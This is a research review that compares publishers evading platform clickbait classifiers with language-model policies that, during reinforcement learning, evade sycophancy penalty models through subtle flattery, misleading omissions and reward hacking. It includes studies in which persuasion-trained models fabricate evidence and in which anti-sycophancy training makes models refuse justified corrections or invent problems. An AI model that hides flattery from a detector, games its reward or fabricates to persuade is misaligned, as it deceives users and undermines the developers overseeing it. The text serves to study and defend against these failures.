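
A platform can discourage evasion by using signals that are hard to fake, as the Kenyan experiment did successfully. Keeping disappointed readers on a site, for example, takes more work than rewording a headline, which an editor can do in a few minutes. The misinformation groups could evade detection easily because deleting a post takes seconds and hinting at a claim requires little skill.

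Evasion has some of the same drawbacks in training as it does for publishers. A reworded headline usually attracts fewer clicks, and subtle sycophancy earns less approval than open flattery in the houseplant example (1.6 against 2.0). But unlike a publisher, a policy doesn't have to pay wages or hire skilled staff. The remaining obstacles are the KL penalty and the difficulty of finding a response that passes, and the developer pays for the computing time for that search.

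The KL penalty is a weak obstacle because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose a flattering phrasing always passes the penalty model and gets a reward of 2.0, while all other responses get 1.0. At the KL-regularised optimum, the extra point multiplies the phrasing's odds by exp(1/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so a phrasing that the reference model uses once in 22,000 responses makes up about half of the trained policy's responses. With β at 1, the multiplier is only 2.7 and the phrasing remains very rare.

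Training first has to sample such a phrasing. With 8,000 responses per update, one that occurs once in 22,000 responses should turn up within about three updates on average. At a β of 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, but a phrasing that starts at one in 485 million would probably never appear in the 4 million responses sampled over 500 updates. When β is low, the difficulty of sampling a phrasing that evades the classifier may therefore limit evasion more than the KL penalty does.

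This estimate assumes that the policy keeps sampling the phrasing at its original rate. But an update that makes slightly disguised flattery more common also makes better-disguised flattery easier to sample. A publisher can also improve its headlines gradually, but an editor has to write each attempt.

Cundy and Gleave's results illustrate that the quality of the writing may do little to limit evasion when β is very low. At a β of 0.001, the policy's answers always followed one template, which began with a label about responding cautiously and the words "Initial reports suggest". The reward model had learned to give low scores to random text and cut-off answers, but this did not stop the policy from using the template. A publisher, by contrast, would soon lose readers if it opened every article this way.

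Commercial training usually rewards more than getting past a detector. If separate signals for correctness and helpfulness lower the reward for a repetitive or empty answer, they discourage evasion much as lost clicks do for a publisher. They offer less protection against an answer that is fluent and accurate but omits the decisive fact, unless at least one signal depends on that fact.

A higher β also penalizes evasion more heavily, as it did in that experiment, but it discourages a change from flattery to candour too. Cundy and Gleave question whether a KL penalty as strong as theirs is practical for the largest models.

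### Notice and time to adapt

Some publishers break a rule because they don't know or misunderstand it. Silverman and Huang planned to phase in the stricter demotion of Pages partly so that publishers would not use engagement bait by accident. Meta also introduced its 2025 rules on unoriginal content gradually. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta to crackdown on ‘unoriginal’ content* (2025), creators could look up why a post was getting little distribution and whether they were at risk of penalties.

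Meta's main evidence that warnings work comes from violations of its general content rules, not from demotions. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Meta concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, and it reserved more severe penalties for the seventh strike onwards.

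The figure does not show how much the warnings helped, because many of these users might have broken the rules only once anyway. To measure the effect, Meta would need a comparable group that received no warning. If Meta counted only the violations it detected, users who learned to hide theirs would also appear to have reformed.

Vincent's observations support a narrower version of Meta's argument. He told the Oslo conference that, anecdotally, some people who had unintentionally shared misinformation corrected it, but that groups and pages spreading it on a massive scale had no intention of changing. The 81 groups that had publicly complained about a notice may have included unusually many determined offenders, which could explain why their behaviour barely changed.

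Advance notice gives publishers time to read a new rule and retrain their staff, but it has no obvious use in training, where an update can start to change the policy after the penalty model scores the first batch. Telling the developer's staff about the penalty a month earlier would not affect the rewards during that month. The penalty also lowers the reward for a flattering response whether the flattery came from a trained habit or from an attempt to please the grader, so there are no accidental offenders for notice to protect.

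A developer could imitate a grace period by starting with a small penalty weight λ and raising it over the run. In theory the schedule makes no difference, because the KL-regularised optimum depends only on the final rewards and the reference model. But the schedule could matter if training doesn't reach the optimum. A slow increase might prevent the text from deteriorating under a sudden heavy penalty. It might also give the policy time to move from open flattery to forms of it that the penalty model doesn't detect.

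Explaining the rule is more promising than delaying it, because a language model can respond to an instruction. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, worked examples usually did better than a bare instruction. If a developer includes the explanation in training prompts, the assistant may give candid answers more often from the start, so training has more of them to reinforce. But an omission that the penalty model misses will still earn the higher reward.

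## Platform methods that still help, and what a laboratory can add

Facebook could retrain its clickbait classifier only after publishers had posted the new headlines and users had seen them. Before release, an AI developer can sample responses from its own policy, have people label the sycophantic ones that the penalty model passed, and retrain the penalty model on those labels. It can also give the labellers the passed responses with the highest rewards, since further training would make these more common.

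### Retraining before release

In the houseplant example with β at 0.1, if retraining led the penalty model to flag 40 percent of subtly sycophantic responses instead of 10 percent, nearly all of the trained policy's responses would be candid.

But suppose the reference model also has an unlabelled habit, such as calling the loss on each box an investment in growth. The habit appears in one in 1,000 responses, users give it an approval of 1.5, and the retrained penalty model never flags it. Training would raise it to about 31 percent of responses, where a second round of labelling would easily find it. A habit that started at one in 100,000 would reach less than half a percent. Later rounds therefore achieve less if the remaining habits are rarer.

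*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds on general response quality. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger gold model, again standing in for people, chose the better response of each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it.

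Optimising hard against the first reward model eventually pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at a large KL divergence, provided each round had restarted from the original policy. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested. The best variant trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Using only the latest labels saved computing time but gave worse results, so a developer should keep its old examples of flattery after the policy has stopped producing them.

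These were very small models, and the gold model was more consistent than human labellers would be. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, obtained a less encouraging result with a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reply as a clinical counsellor. They collected responses in which the policy had exploited the reward model, used them to make about 15,000 new comparisons, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. A new policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, mostly through different behaviours. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons (78.5 and 78.6 percent), so that test did not reveal the exploitation.

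Baldo and colleagues' preferred method updates the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores and proposes at most one new penalty for a suspicious pattern. A smaller model checks every response against the active penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. On MindEval, an external benchmark of mental health conversations, the policy trained this way averaged 3.84 near the end of training, compared with 3.39 for a policy trained on the reward model alone. It also scored higher on creative writing, with 60.8 compared with 56.0.

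Checking every response takes extra computing time, and the method can react only to patterns that have already appeared. To penalise the houseplant answer, the language model would also have to detect the missing $34. Wang and colleagues warn that when an evaluator and a policy keep adapting to each other, the result can be reward hacking that is better hidden. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside this loop.

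### Measurement outside the classifier

Platforms get such evidence from user surveys and from people who review random samples of posts. Both methods suit assistants, but reviewers make mistakes too. In a November 2018 note, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that for some types of content, the company's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released the note among its correspondence.

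Errors of this size can hide most of an improvement. Suppose labellers misjudge one in ten sycophantic responses and one in ten sound ones. If the share of sycophantic responses falls from 4 to 2 percent, the share labelled sycophantic falls only from 13.2 to 11.6 percent, because most of the responses given that label are sound. Having several people judge each response would reduce the problem.

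A change in labelling can also look like a change in the fault. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant should therefore have the same people label both, without telling them which version wrote which response. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, which would make the measurement less independent if the AI missed the same violations as Meta's enforcement systems.

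Automated graders raise the same concern. GLM 5.2 both proposed Baldo and colleagues' penalties and judged their main MindEval results, so the policy might have improved only by GLM's standards. When they had other models rescore the conversations, the gap under one of them, Kimi K3, was almost identical (4.05 against 3.59). Bhalla and Gligorić's comparison of verdicts under opposite nudges avoids this problem because it needs neither a judge model nor a correct answer.

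Users can supply independent evidence if the developer asks them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate ratings with ratings given after the outcome was known. In their main setting, a simulated customer with a requirement, such as an 8K television, asks an assistant about three products. The assistant can see all the products' features and the customer cannot. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase as

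true utility = lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid

A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase did not meet the requirement scored −1.

When Liang and colleagues trained a Llama model on simulated customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customers instead rated the assistant after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and true utility rose together. The assistant trained on delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

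An immediate rating depends on the user's expectations, which the assistant can influence. A user who heard in March that their houseplant business was brilliant may rate the answer highly, but by June they will see on their bank statement that they are losing $4 a box. Delayed ratings are slow and partly reflect luck. They also don't capture the harm of wrongly discouraging someone, because a person who never starts a good business doesn't see the profit it would have made.

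Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the outcome. They argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to exploit them, as long as the simulation's predictions do not depend on what the assistant said. A developer that trains on delayed or simulated ratings still has to check the result with some other measure kept out of training.

### Graded penalties near a boundary

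Zuckerberg's note also proposed reducing a post's distribution gradually as it came closer to breaking the rules, with clickbait and misinformation as the main targets. Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to the line, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. According to Zuckerberg, this happened wherever the company drew the line, so moving the line would not remove the incentive to publish near it. Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) reported the plan the same day.

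A small model shows how steep the reduction has to be. Let x be how close a post is to the line, from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for one at the line, and suppose that

engagement = 1 + x

reach factor = 1 − kx

If Facebook acts only at the line, k is 0 and a publisher does best just short of the line. With k at 0.6, the product of the two is highest at x = 1/3, so the publisher still gains by being somewhat sensational. The harmless post does best only when k is at least 1. So a graded demotion that is too gentle moves publishers back from the line but still leaves them a reason to approach it. Zuckerberg did not publish the curve Facebook used or any measurement of its effect on what people posted.

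Training can use the same idea. Suppose a response's sycophancy, s, ranges from 0 to 1, and its approval is 1 + s. Under a pass-or-fail penalty, the response that earns the most is as sycophantic as it can be without failing. Many of the lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment similarly had scores just below the detector's threshold. If the penalty is instead λs, with λ above 1, the least sycophantic response earns the most.

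This works only if the score measures how serious the fault is, but a classifier's score usually measures its confidence that a fault is present. The answer that omits the $34 is seriously misleading but may score 0.1, while a harmless "Great question!" may score 0.8. A finer scale would then only give the policy more detailed guidance on how to lower its score. To avoid this, the developer would have to train the penalty model to predict labellers' ratings of how much each response would mislead the user.

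Papadatos and Freedman used a graded probe, and several of Mohsin and colleagues' reward terms are also graded. Both experiments reduced some forms of sycophancy, but neither was designed to compare a graded penalty with a pass-or-fail one, so the advantage of graded penalties for assistants remains theoretical.

### Labelling the fault and not its usual phrases

A penalty aimed at a phrase may have little effect beyond that phrase. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost nothing to about 60 percent when they trained on the reward model alone. The share rose in the same way under their changing penalties, until a penalty that explicitly covered the opening took effect. If the reward model had favoured openly flattering words, a penalty on "brilliant" might not have reduced the use of "visionary".

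Most of Mohsin and colleagues' reward terms compare answers, which avoids this dependence on wording. An assistant should keep its verdict when the user adds pressure but no evidence, and change it when the evidence changes.

For the houseplant plan, a developer could write four prompts. In two of them, each box sells for $30 but costs $34, and in the other two it costs $20. One prompt in each pair comes from a neutral user and the other from a user who has dreamed of the business for years. The assistant's verdict should depend on the cost and not on how much the user wants the business. An assistant that always praises the plan or always criticizes it fails this test.

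The method also works for questions of opinion, because it compares the assistant's answers with one another and does not need a correct answer. It requires several responses where an ordinary label requires one, and it tests only the facts that someone thought to vary.

### Overcorrection

Penalties also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In January 2025, Meta's global affairs chief Joel Kaplan admitted in a post that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025). A publisher can appeal against a mistaken demotion, or complain in public as Spider's Web did, but a policy learns to avoid whatever the penalty model flags, including deserved praise.

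Suppose a user presents a sound business plan. Deserved praise gets an approval of 1.8, but its wording resembles flattery, so the penalty model flags it 60 percent of the time. With λ at 3, its average reward is 0. A reply that invents a problem gets an approval of 0.8 and is never flagged, so its reward is 0.8 and training teaches the assistant to invent problems. For praise to win, the penalty model must flag less than a third of it. A heavier penalty requires a more accurate penalty model. At a λ of 8, which would be enough to make candour win in the original houseplant example, the limit drops to 12.5 percent.

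The best measurements of overcorrection concern changes of mind. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, it received a passage of evidence. The researchers defined

unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned under pressure ÷ correct first answers

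rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ wrong first answers

A good assistant has a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating. Ma and colleagues used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points. But the model's rational updating also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it. The model had apparently learned to resist changing its answer, even for a good reason.

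The training reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. In nine of those 12, rational updating also fell for at least one way of presenting the evidence, although some of the drops were only a point or two. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before the training and yielded more afterward.

Ma and colleagues then trained on both kinds of example. On the fact-checking dataset, the Llama model's unsupported yielding fell by 26.4 points and its rational updating rose slightly. Labels for justified changes of mind can therefore prevent much of the damage, but in seven of the 16 combinations the two abilities did not both improve.

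*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar problem. After a model answered wrongly, a simulated user suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's reinforcement-learning method accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent. This test is harder to interpret than Ma and colleagues' because the user gave no evidence, and a model that accepted every such suggestion would also accept the wrong ones.

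A fairer standard is whether the support available at the time justified changing an answer, regardless of which answer was correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* and compare how models respond to a user and to a source that the prompt describes as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the source's 27 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus, but Opus also usually disregarded the trustworthy source.

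The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic, in instructions that mentioned only the user. The models became less sycophantic, but they also followed the source less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). A user's false claim influenced the models about as much even when they were told that the user would never see the answer. This suggests that the models were giving too much weight to claims in the prompt rather than seeking approval. These interventions did not involve training with a penalty, so the size of the trade-off may differ for models trained that way. Still, a developer who reports only a fall in sycophancy may have built an assistant that is harder to correct.

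### Changing the reward

A platform can change how its feed rewards engagement. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Facebook in 2021 stopped giving political posts extra reach based on predictions that people would comment on them or share them. But publishers still wanted clicks, because visitors to their own sites brought in advertising money. A policy in training has no outside source of reward, so a developer who changes the reward changes everything that training selects for.

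Reducing the weight on approval does little unless the reduction is large. In the houseplant example, the penalty cancels only two-fifths of the extra approval for subtle sycophancy, so the developer would have to cut the weight below 40 percent of its original value before candid answers scored higher than subtly sycophantic ones. Approval also reflects whether answers are clear and useful, so the assistant would learn less about those qualities too.

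*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends the more selective change of giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with an appropriate correction, and rewarding warranted disagreement. The developer must then recognise when a correction is due, which is as hard as detecting that one is missing. Liang and colleagues' delayed ratings avoid that problem because the outcome shows whether the advice was good.

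Another option is to replace users' approval with a judge that follows written rules. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting this, because they trace sycophancy to people's preferences and not to a failure in learning them. But a rubric for supportiveness can reward agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Baldo and colleagues add that a rubric rewards only what its authors thought to include. They cite a study in which psychiatrists using a shared rubric agreed poorly about the quality of a model's responses.

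### Limiting and undoing training

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from the reference model, whether towards candour or subtler flattery, so it helps preserve any sycophancy the reference model has. Before starting reinforcement learning, Mohsin and colleagues therefore improved the reference model by fine-tuning it on answers given without pressure.

In the houseplant example, with β at 0.5, training roughly doubles the ratio of subtle to candid responses. If the reference model writes one subtle response for every six candid ones, the trained policy writes about one for every three. If earlier fine-tuning has reduced the reference model's ratio to one to 60, the trained policy's is only about one to 29. The earlier fine-tuning adds a stage of training and requires a supply of candid examples, which people have to check for omissions.

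Off-policy training gives the policy fewer chances to learn what a detector misses, usually with somewhat lower performance, but it does not correct a misleading reward. In Liang and colleagues' work, delayed ratings improved both DPO and on-policy training, which suggests that DPO had also been learning from users' mistaken first impressions. Ma and colleagues' overcorrected models were also trained with DPO, so a model can overgeneralize from a fixed set of examples even when it has no opportunity to find loopholes by trial and error.

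Stopping training early takes fewer resources than changing the penalties. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the MindEval score of the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. Stopping at the peak would have recovered 0.30 points, two-thirds of the advantage that the changing penalties gave at the end of training. In creative writing, it would have recovered 2.9 points of a 4.8-point advantage. But the reward kept rising after the peak, so the developer would need an independent measure to know when to stop. Stopping also ends training for every skill at once, and mathematics may still be improving when candour begins to decline.

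If the developer notices the problem too late, it can discard the policy, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that discarding a policy often works better than trying to repair it. When they continued each round from the previous round's policy, a policy that had over-optimised badly did not recover, even with a newer reward model. Starting each round from a partial blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable.

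Restarting wastes the computing time spent on the abandoned run and loses its improvements, and Wolf and colleagues note that repeated restarts limit how much the policy can gain. But restarting also erases whatever the policy had learned about the penalty model's weaknesses. Facebook could retrain its classifier or restore an old ranking system, but publishers would still know which headlines had worked.

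## Cases where the two kinds of evasion mix

Feeds and AI laboratories each have more than one optimiser. In a feed, publishers optimise, and so do the ranking models, which learn from engagement. At an AI laboratory, staff add to the training algorithm's optimisation by choosing between trained models partly by what users like. Publishers can also tune their own language models, and users change what they click to influence what they see next.

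### The ranker as an optimiser

If a kind of clickbait draws many clicks and the demotion classifier misses it, the ranking models will learn to predict more clicks for similar posts and rank them higher. This can happen even if no publisher changes what it writes.

Suppose 1,000 posts compete for places in a user's feed. 900 are sound and 100 are clickbait, and the classifier catches 80 of the clickbait posts. Demotion keeps those 80 out of the feed, while a tenth of the sound posts and half of the missed clickbait score high enough to appear. The user sees 90 sound posts and 10 clickbait posts, so missed clickbait makes up 10 percent of the feed although it was 2 percent of the candidates.

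The ranker has only selected among existing posts. If the publishers of the 80 caught posts now copy the wording that passed, and half of those posts also score high enough, 50 of the 140 high-scoring posts will be clickbait, or about 36 percent. That further increase requires publishers to create new posts. Training a policy combines both steps, because the policy generates new responses and each update selects among them.

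Platforms have measured the effect of ranking by giving some users a chronological feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and that the effects lasted for months or years. But publishers write the same posts for users with either feed, so the comparison cannot show how ranking changes what publishers write. It also doesn't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ordinary feeds used many other signals and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters.

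*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a comparison of this kind that Twitter ran. Twitter's ranking models used signals such as a tweet's topic and the user's past engagement with the author. Using past engagement could give bait a lasting effect, because a user who engages with an account's bait may see more of that account later.

Ranking by engagement does not always favour worse material. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in users' chronological Twitter timelines than in their engagement-ranked ones. But it notes that the ranked timeline resists spam from accounts that gain space in the chronological one simply by posting often. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), users engaged more with the ranked timeline but saw fewer tweets with news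 links, though the news they did see was better, according to the title. These results show that the ranker changes the mix of posts, but they do not show how much it promotes clickbait that the classifier missed.

Because the platform owns the ranker, it can check a new one before release, as the laboratory does, by running it on stored posts, having people label the top-ranked posts that the classifier passed, and retraining the classifier on those labels. Penalties on sources can help if the classifier catches some of a page's bait, because they also reduce the reach of the bait it misses. Keeping the classifier secret does not help, because the ranker responds to clicks, not to information about the classifier. Giving clicks less weight in the ranking reduces how much the ranker favors bait and gives publishers less reason to write it.

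### Choosing between models by user tests

A laboratory's release process can favour sycophancy that training has left in place. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It often tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one candidate, and tries it on a small number of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the model.

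Suppose eight candidates pass the penalty model but still differ in general quality and in the subtle sycophancy it misses. If these traits vary independently and by the same amount, and users value them equally, the most popular candidate will on average be one standard deviation above the mean in both. If the developer repeats this five times, starting each round from the previous winner and with similar variation, subtle sycophancy will rise by about five standard deviations, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

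Wang and colleagues note that over-optimisation also occurs when a developer only selects among a model's responses, so choosing among finished models should carry a similar but much smaller risk.

The best evidence is the April 2025 update, which OpenAI launched because users in its tests liked it. This shows that users in tests can approve of a sycophantic model, but not that they would choose one over a more candid rival, or that such a model had first passed a sycophancy penalty. OpenAI also wrote that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss the problem.

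Because people make these choices, some platform methods work again. If staff know in advance that excessive sycophancy will block a launch, they have a reason to look for it before they propose a change. Managers can examine a team's changes more closely if its earlier ones made the model more sycophantic. Secrecy also helps if a separate group keeps the test prompts and reports only whether a candidate passed.

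The developer can use both blind labelling and delayed ratings, and should treat the resulting sycophancy score as a veto. If it averages that score with approval, high enough approval can outweigh a candidate's sycophancy, just as the billion-point scores of some Facebook posts outweighed their demotions.

### Publishers with tuned language models

A publisher can train a language model on its audience's reactions, which makes the publisher also a developer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

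For each source text, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The next table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other tasks.

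| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One social media post by the trained Qwen or Llama model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78. A sales pitch by a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Campaign statements also used more populist language after training.

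El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. Their summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation. The largest increase was 189 percent, for disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which went from about 17 messages to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose only from about 9 messages to 13, which could easily be chance.

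The disinformation test is also narrow. It checks whether a message contains a number or other quantitative claim that is missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and pass a false claim without a figure. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

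El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing participants pairs of product descriptions. Participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), close to its simulated win rate. The significance test treated every choice as independent, but only 38 people made them and the same 49 products recurred, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

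El and Zou's models had no demotion classifier to evade. The study does show that rewarding popularity, the pressure behind evasion, can make messages less accurate.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, took the same question further and added a penalty. In their experiments, a model acted as prosecutor in cases taken from the trial records of London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and rewarded them mainly for how much they raised the juror's stated probability of conviction.

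After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter model moved a juror who began at 10 percent up by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Explaining which strategies were unacceptable reduced their use before training, but the effect faded as training continued. Models trained to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it but still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Some fabrications may not have been deliberate, because the original training had made the models worse at recognising their own false claims.

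Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable strategy that a judge model found. A juror's belief that starts at 10 percent can rise by at most 0.9, so the penalties for three kinds of strategy cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 steps, the models used these strategies 55 to 57 percent less, but their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Coercion, such as urging the juror to change their belief, fell more than distortion of the facts. The penalty counted each kind of strategy once per trial, so a second fabrication didn't reduce the reward further.

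The same judge model supplied the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can reduce the strategies a judge detects, but it cannot rule out evasion.

A commercial version of this training already exists. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text, in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in wording, treating the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as better. They then used reinforcement learning to raise AdLlama's scores, with a KL penalty and a length penalty, which they added because AdLlama tended to write too much.

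In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 percent, compared with about 3.1 percent for those given a model trained only to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The AdLlama group also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads. The main results do not cover accuracy, so they do not show whether the extra clicks came from clearer or more misleading text.

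AdLlama's text is selected further after training, as advertisers choose which suggestions to use and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. But the reward model learned only from past ads and did not update on clicks that AdLlama's own text received. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding such updates, which would let the model discover new ways to attract clicks, including any that Meta's classifiers miss.

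A tuned model makes rewording easier for an ordinary publisher, which reduces one part of c in the earlier evasion formula, but the publisher still has to learn what the classifier catches. It could use its traffic records to train a copy of the classifier, then train its language model against the copy, with thousands of attempts per update. But the copy would have its own errors, so the real classifier would still catch some posts that passed the copy.

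Secrecy therefore still slows these publishers, and penalties on sources threaten their future reach. What readers do after clicking becomes a more useful signal as rewording gets easier. A model's developer can add a penalty during training, as Wei and colleagues did, and a company that offers fine-tuning can refuse some uses. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material but accepted their sales and social media data. A publisher can avoid such restrictions by tuning an open model on its own computers.

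### Users who steer the system

A user may like a song to get more of its genre, or avoid liking a favourite song for fear of hearing nothing else, though platforms and laboratories usually treat a like as a sign of enjoyment. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way on a custom-built music player. It analysed data from 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions.

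Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, others learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third group learned neither. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the general population's taste. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

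Participants who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs on average. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more information.

The instructions could have prompted some of this behaviour by hinting at what the researchers wanted. But participants who were told about listening time rated fewer songs than the group given no information, even though their instructions did not mention ratings. In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent described how they steer algorithms in everyday life. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between attempts. One participant had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more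 punk.

Steering distorts the data that platforms and developers use as a reward, though it is not evasion in the sense of hiding a fault from a classifier. Cen and colleagues warn that it can also mislead user tests. Suppose people enjoy 50 of every 100 songs under an old recommender and click "like" on 20 percent of those, giving 10 likes. Under a new recommender they enjoy only 40, but they click "like" on 30 percent of those to push it towards better choices, giving 12 likes. A company that counted likes would choose the new recommender, even though people enjoy fewer of its songs.

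Users of an assistant might similarly reward agreement to get more encouragement in future, even if they doubt the answer. Others might reward a blunt answer to discourage flattery. Cen and colleagues studied only music, so their experiment does not show which kind of steering is more common with assistants. Users could also steer an assistant through its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

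Penalties make little sense here, because users who steer an assistant have usually done nothing wrong. Keeping the reward secret would help only partly, since people have their own theories about what influences algorithms. A better remedy is to ask users separately whether an answer was accurate and whether they want more answers in that style. The developer can then use the second reply to adjust tone without treating it as evidence that the answer was right. Labels from people who will never use that assistant again are a further check, because those people gain nothing by steering it.
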